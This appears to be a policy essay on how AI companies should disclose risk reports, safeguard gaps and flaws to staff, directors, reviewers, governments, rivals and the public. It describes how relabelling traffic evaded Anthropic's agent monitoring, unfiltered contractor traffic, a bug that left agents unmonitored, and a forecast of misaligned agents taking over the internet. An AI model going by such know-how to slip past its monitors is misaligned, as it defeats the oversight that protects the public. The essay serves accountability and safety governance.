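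Anthropic had handled another cryptographic weakness very differently about four months earlier. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. On July 28 the company published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in powers of two, so halving it means that an attack that should take 2^128 steps would take 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

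*Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, published by eSecurity Planet, reports that the research took Claude Mythos Preview about 60 hours. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. No user had to change anything, and nobody will now build a product on its weak design.

Publication also made the claim easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could run the code for such an attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. Outsiders can't check the December discoveries this way. Two companies found weaknesses separately and the NCSC vouched for the result. That is good evidence that the problem is real, but it gives outsiders little idea of how serious it is.

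On November 30 Anthropic published a third piece of research, on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. Because the NSA's unrelated warning came two days later, many people confused the two. Johnson called the disclosure process messy and confusing.

| Discovery | Did people rely on the cryptography? | Could an attacker use it now? | What Anthropic made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | No | There was nothing to attack | The attack |
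| Post-quantum algorithms, November | Yes, increasingly | No, it needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist | The research |
| Unnamed algorithms, December | Yes | Apparently not yet | That the weaknesses exist |

Anthropic published the details when doing so would expose nobody and withheld them when it would expose many people. A company could sort the passages of a threat model in the same way. As with HAWK, disclosing a weakness in a safeguard that the company has designed but not yet switched on would expose nobody, so the company can ask the public to attack the design.

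### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies already have a private channel for warning one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI systems, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement would cover the format L4's filter misses, but neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among the six.

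Outsiders know little about how the Forum's members use it. The Forum hasn't published a regular count of warnings or of the repairs that followed. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using it to share information about Chinese competitors copying their models. Sharing this protects the companies' revenue as well as safety, so it is weak evidence that they would share an embarrassing fault. A better test would be whether Anthropic warned the other members in April about its unfiltered contractor traffic, four months before it told the public, but public information doesn't show whether it did.

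Rivals can also look for each other's mistakes directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models to find problems their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Such tests are useful, but they can't reveal faults in unreleased models.

### Antitrust

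US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output especially harshly, but usually judge exchanges of information by their effects on competition. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems if companies did it properly. They contrasted this with sharing prices or business plans.

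On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

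Altman's view is right for most of what a threat model contains. L4's company could tell rivals which format its filter misses, and customers would lose nothing. If it also told them its release date, it would be sharing a business plan. If all the companies agreed to release nothing until May, they would be limiting what customers could buy, which is close to what the subscribers allege. A waiver would be much more useful for such an agreement than for a warning about a broken filter.

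The lawsuit could still discourage harmless warnings, because a cautious lawyer may prefer that competitors don't talk at all. Written guidance with examples would help. Companies could also send warnings to a government office that passes them on, so that rivals never have to talk directly. Anthropic and OpenAI both took their cryptographic findings to the government. CAISI, which already tests their models, would be a better choice than an agency that might want to use the flaw.

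## Which readers should get which parts?

A company that wants to warn rivals about a broken filter without revealing a release date has to decide who should see each passage of its threat model. Most of these decisions are easy. For the hard ones, the company needs a rule, and readers need a way to object when the company applies it badly.

### Three designs

The table sets out how each design would work if a company ran it well.

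| Design | Who decides | Who can appeal | How long a restriction lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad circulation | Anyone who wants to remove a passage gives a written reason, and someone who didn't write the report approves it | Any reader who sees the redaction notice, to a director or reviewer who gains nothing from the release | Until a fixed date, when the passage goes back in unless someone renews the reason |
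| Restricted circulation | The document's owner names each reader and the task they need it for | Anyone the owner turns down, if they know the document exists | Until the owner adds a reader |
| Tiered access | The author assigns each passage to a version, and a reviewer checks the choice | Readers of any version, who can ask for a passage to move | Until an agreed event, such as a repair, moves the passage to a wider version |

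Companies can combine these approaches. Anthropic has tiers of access and promises to minimize redactions for ordinary staff and the public. But its policy doesn't set an expiry date for redactions or give readers a formal way to appeal them.

Broad circulation can fail because exceptions accumulate. In METR's November study, each redaction may have had a good reason, but together they removed most of the best evidence. A director who had to approve all the redactions together would at least have to look at what remained. Publishing too much is a rarer failure but a worse one, because a company that publishes a dangerous sentence by mistake can't take it back.

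People may not notice when restricted circulation fails, because the reader who would have spotted the error isn't on the list and doesn't know there is anything to ask for, as with the FBI agents in New York in June 2001. Owners also tend to name the people they already work with. Restricted circulation suits short, dangerous details that will soon be out of date, such as the format that gets past the invented L4 filter.

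Tiered access depends on people sorting the material honestly. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a machine-learning conference, warns that authors could deliberately label a dangerous item harmless, or label a harmless one dangerous to avoid the work of publishing it. Under the proposal, a confidential panel would read the restricted material and could move it to a more open tier. An AI company could give an outside reviewer the same power.

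Restrictions on access should also have an end point. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, logged reasons for redactions, and release once the risk has fallen or a mitigation exists. Tying release to an event makes sense for a biological detail that may stay dangerous for decades. But with a software fault, the company controls when that event happens, so it should also have to set a release date.

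### How many readers?

In a simple model, adding readers raises both the chance of a leak and the chance that someone catches an error. Suppose each of *n* readers independently has a probability *p* of leaking the document within a year and a probability *q* of spotting a particular serious error. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Likewise, the chance that someone catches the error is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

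Let *p* be 0.0005, half the leak rate in the earlier examples, and let *q* be 0.01. Both numbers are invented.

| Readers | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance that someone catches the error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 200 | 10% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% |

Going from 20 readers to 200 raises the chance of catching the error by almost 70 percentage points and the chance of a leak by about 9. Going from 200 to 2,000 raises the chance of catching the error by only about 13 points and the chance of a leak by 54. Among 200 readers, somebody has probably already caught the error, but each additional reader could still leak.

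The best number of readers depends on how harmful a leak would be. If a leak did as much harm as missing the error, the best number would be about 310. If a leak were ten times as harmful, it would be about 70. At twenty times, even one extra reader would hardly be worth the risk, because each reader is only twenty times as likely to catch the error as to leak. This is a good argument for splitting the document, because removing the name of the format from the L4 report makes a leak much less harmful, so the company can show the rest to far more people.

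The model can be misleading, though, because real readers are not independent. Suppose the 200 readers belong to 20 teams of ten, and people on the same team notice the same things. The chance of catching the error then falls to 18%, the same as with 20 readers, but any of the 200 can still leak the report. Leaks can also have a common cause. A hacker who breaks into the system that stores the report gets it whether it has 20 readers or 2,000. Attackers tried something similar when METR accidentally exposed an internal system.

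Expertise also matters more than the number of readers. A specialist with a 50% chance of spotting the error is as likely to catch it as about 69 of the model's ordinary readers combined. The chance that at least one of those 69 would leak the report is 3.4%, compared with 0.05% for the specialist.

Some errors are almost impossible to spot by reading. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in Anthropic's offices in March testing the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting gave the traffic a different label, and the monitoring missed it. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Two hundred people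 reading a description of the monitoring would probably have missed the labelling flaw, because its designers would have described what they meant the monitoring to do.

The model also treats every leak as equally harmful. A leaked risk rating might embarrass L4's company, while a leak of the format could help someone get instructions for a weapon.

### Matching passages to readers

The table below lists the parts of the report that each group can use. It omits the risk team, which writes the report and needs all of it. The entries apply to a company that hasn't yet fixed the gaps it knows about.

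| Reader | Scenario | Evidence on capability | Safeguards and gaps | Judgment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other staff | All but the most dangerous steps: they need to know what a safeguard is for | Scores and test design: they may spot a bad test | The size of each gap: they may know of another like it | All of it: they can contest the reasoning | All of it: they have to carry it out |
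| Directors | A summary: they set priorities and don't check the biology | Results and uncertainty: the company's thresholds depend on them | Size and repair date: enough to justify a delay | All of it, with staff objections: they test management's view | All of it, in advance: they can still stop it |
| Outside reviewers | All of it, for specialists: they check that the steps are right | Raw results: they look for mistakes in method | All of it, read at the company: they test the figures | All of it, with drafts: they see what changed | All of it: they check that it follows from the evidence |
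| Governments | Full detail for the agency that would respond: it has to prepare | Results, with a right to inspect the rest: enforcement needs proof | Size and repair date, with details to inspect at the company: a stored copy could leak | All of it: they can compare companies | All of it, before release: an order may come too late afterwards |
| Rival companies | New dangers their models may share: they can prepare | The test that revealed the danger: they can run it too | The fault, if they may have it: they can fix their own | The public version: more detail wouldn't help them repair anything | The public version: advance plans raise antitrust problems |
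| Defenders | The step they can block: a DNA seller needs to know what to look for | The main result: it tells them how urgent the work is | Usually nothing extra: they can't repair the company's filter | The public version: it helps them set priorities | Advance warning, if they need time to prepare |
| The public | An outline: it adds little to what attackers know | Scores, methods and uncertainty, without dangerous prompts: scientists can dispute them | The size of a gap, unless that shows the way in: people can judge the rating | All of it, with the reasoning: it barely helps attackers | All of it, once made: people can object |

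No one gets the most dangerous details just by being senior. A junior engineer who maintains the filter needs to know the format to repair it, but a director can delay L4 without that knowledge. Reviewers see the most, but no single organisation has to see everything. Anthropic's policy allows it to divide a review by subject, provided every section goes to at least one reviewer, so a biosecurity group could read the chapters on weapons but not those on AI research.

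When the adversary is a misaligned model, the safeguards column needs a further split. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch specific violations. A company can usually publish its alignment practices without revealing a weakness, but it should be more careful about disclosing exactly how its monitors work.

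### What others have proposed

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also matches content to readers, but with fewer groups. Only governments would learn the details of how a company trains its models and plans to use them. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive the evidence on risks, incidents and safeguards. For L4, only the government would see the list of biology data used in training, while the government, rivals and experts would all see the test results and the measures against jailbreaks.

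Developers would have to contribute reports to receive them. They might also pay a deposit, which they would get back gradually if they took part in good faith. Government agencies would need good security, technical skill, the authority to act and enough independence to act impartially. Kolt and colleagues admitted that their categories overlap, because a new alignment technique can be both a safety measure and a commercially valuable capability.

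The proposal doesn't list the public as a recipient. It is reasonable to withhold the name of L4's format from the public, but not the rating or the release decision. If experts inside the scheme disagreed with a company, nobody outside it would know. Part of the work took place at Google DeepMind, and the proposal protects trade secrets better than it provides for public criticism.

Later proposals would give the public more information. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues recommended a public summary of how companies use AI internally, with details for regulators and trusted reviewers. Companies would report after any significant change and at least every 90 days. But each company would decide what to publish until the risks of disclosure are clearer.

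In September, Charnock and colleagues proposed that outside evaluators embedded in AI companies publish detailed reports at least every three months. Each company could redact a narrow range of sensitive information, and the evaluators would control the rest of the text and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board and, as the system matured, to the government.

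The September proposal is better because it leaves less up to the company, which has the most to lose from an unwelcome finding. But companies might refuse to take part. An exit clause could attract them by letting a company block publication of the findings, in which case the public would learn only the purpose and dates of the review. Charnock and colleagues discuss this option but call for guarantees that companies can't block publication. They are right, because companies would use the clause when the findings were bad.

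The NeurIPS proposal instead puts the burden of secrecy on the people who want it. Researchers who couldn't show their evidence even to vetted reviewers would have to say so publicly, and a paper whose main empirical contribution depended on that evidence would be unsuitable for the conference. Risk reports could follow a similar rule. If L4's company wouldn't let any outsider check its filter figures, it couldn't use them to support a rating of "low".

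These proposals also disagree about how to share safety information with rival companies. Kolt and colleagues would have companies share it privately, whereas Cotra prefers publication. Until a fault like L4's is repaired, private sharing is still the only safe option. For test methods that don't help attackers, publication is simpler and also reaches developers outside any agreement.

Companies' existing promises to governments are weaker than these proposals. Google DeepMind's framework lists what the company may share about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk, including test results and plans for safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework 50% on sharing information with governments and other companies, because words like "may" and "aim to" left the commitment vague.

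### An unfixed gap

The gap in L4's filter is the easier kind to report, because the company can publish the size of the gap and share the format only with the engineers who will fix it, the reviewer who checks the published figure, and any rivals that may have the same fault. If the filter is still broken at the reviewer's 90-day deadline, a director rather than the risk team should decide whether to keep the format secret, because the team has a reason to hide its own delay.

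Other gaps can't be split like this. An attacker who learned only that Anthropic's filters didn't run on contractor traffic would have known where to go. While the gap was open, only a director, an outside reviewer and the people who could close it should have read about it. Anthropic could have told the rest of the staff that a passage about safeguards was missing. An engineer who doesn't know about one unfiltered stream is less likely to report another, so the restriction should last days rather than months.

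Most of this is unnecessary if the company fixes the problem quickly. METR found a bug that left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. If a company needs two months for a fix and wants to keep selling the model in the meantime, its directors should have to approve that in writing.

### An embarrassing finding

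Suppose L4's company cut its biological safety review from six weeks to two to release the model in March. News of the cut would badly embarrass the company, but it wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. By the counterfactual test, the company has no public-safety reason to hide the cut from anyone.

There are still arguments for confidentiality. Kolt and colleagues suggested removing the developer's name from damaging reports before other companies and experts read them. Charnock and colleagues suggested in their April paper that outside reviewers could agree to keep some reviews confidential, which might make companies more open with them. They also noted that a company might examine itself less closely if it had to publish its findings.

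That last worry is serious, but less so when the company has already committed to regular assessments and an outsider can check whether it did them properly. Anonymity wouldn't hide much, because only a few companies build the most capable models, and Kolt and colleagues conceded that readers might recognise a developer from its tests.

The company should therefore publish the finding, after a short period to correct factual errors. In September, Charnock and colleagues said that companies shouldn't be able to redact findings "simply because they are unfavorable". They report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the same limit while still allowing redactions for commercially sensitive information. L4's company might try to use that exception by calling its review schedule a business secret. A reviewer can check that claim by asking whether knowing the schedule would help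 a rival build a better model, and in this case it wouldn't.

### High risk, but development continues

Suppose L4's risk team rates the danger as high, and the chief executive wants to release the model anyway because rivals' models are just as dangerous. Publishing the rating would tell attackers little, but it might frighten customers and give lawyers evidence. The company would want secrecy for those reasons, but they matter much less than telling people about a risk they may have to bear.

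Amodei has shown that a chief executive can publish an alarming judgment without giving attackers instructions. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI development, not stopping it, and said that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. But this forecast was about the industry, which makes it easier to publish than a statement that the company's own product is dangerous today.

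Anthropic's policy commits it to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk, even if the company's contribution to the total risk is small. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its contribution is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its report and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out any benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

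Most of that reasoning should stay in the public version. In April, Charnock and colleagues warned that companies could point to competitors with weaker internal controls as an excuse not to improve their own. Directors should see the argument before they approve the release, and regulators should see it early enough to intervene. The comparison with rivals especially needs to be public, because rivals know things about their own safeguards that the company may not. If L4's company says that nobody else's filter is better, a competitor with a better one can disprove this.
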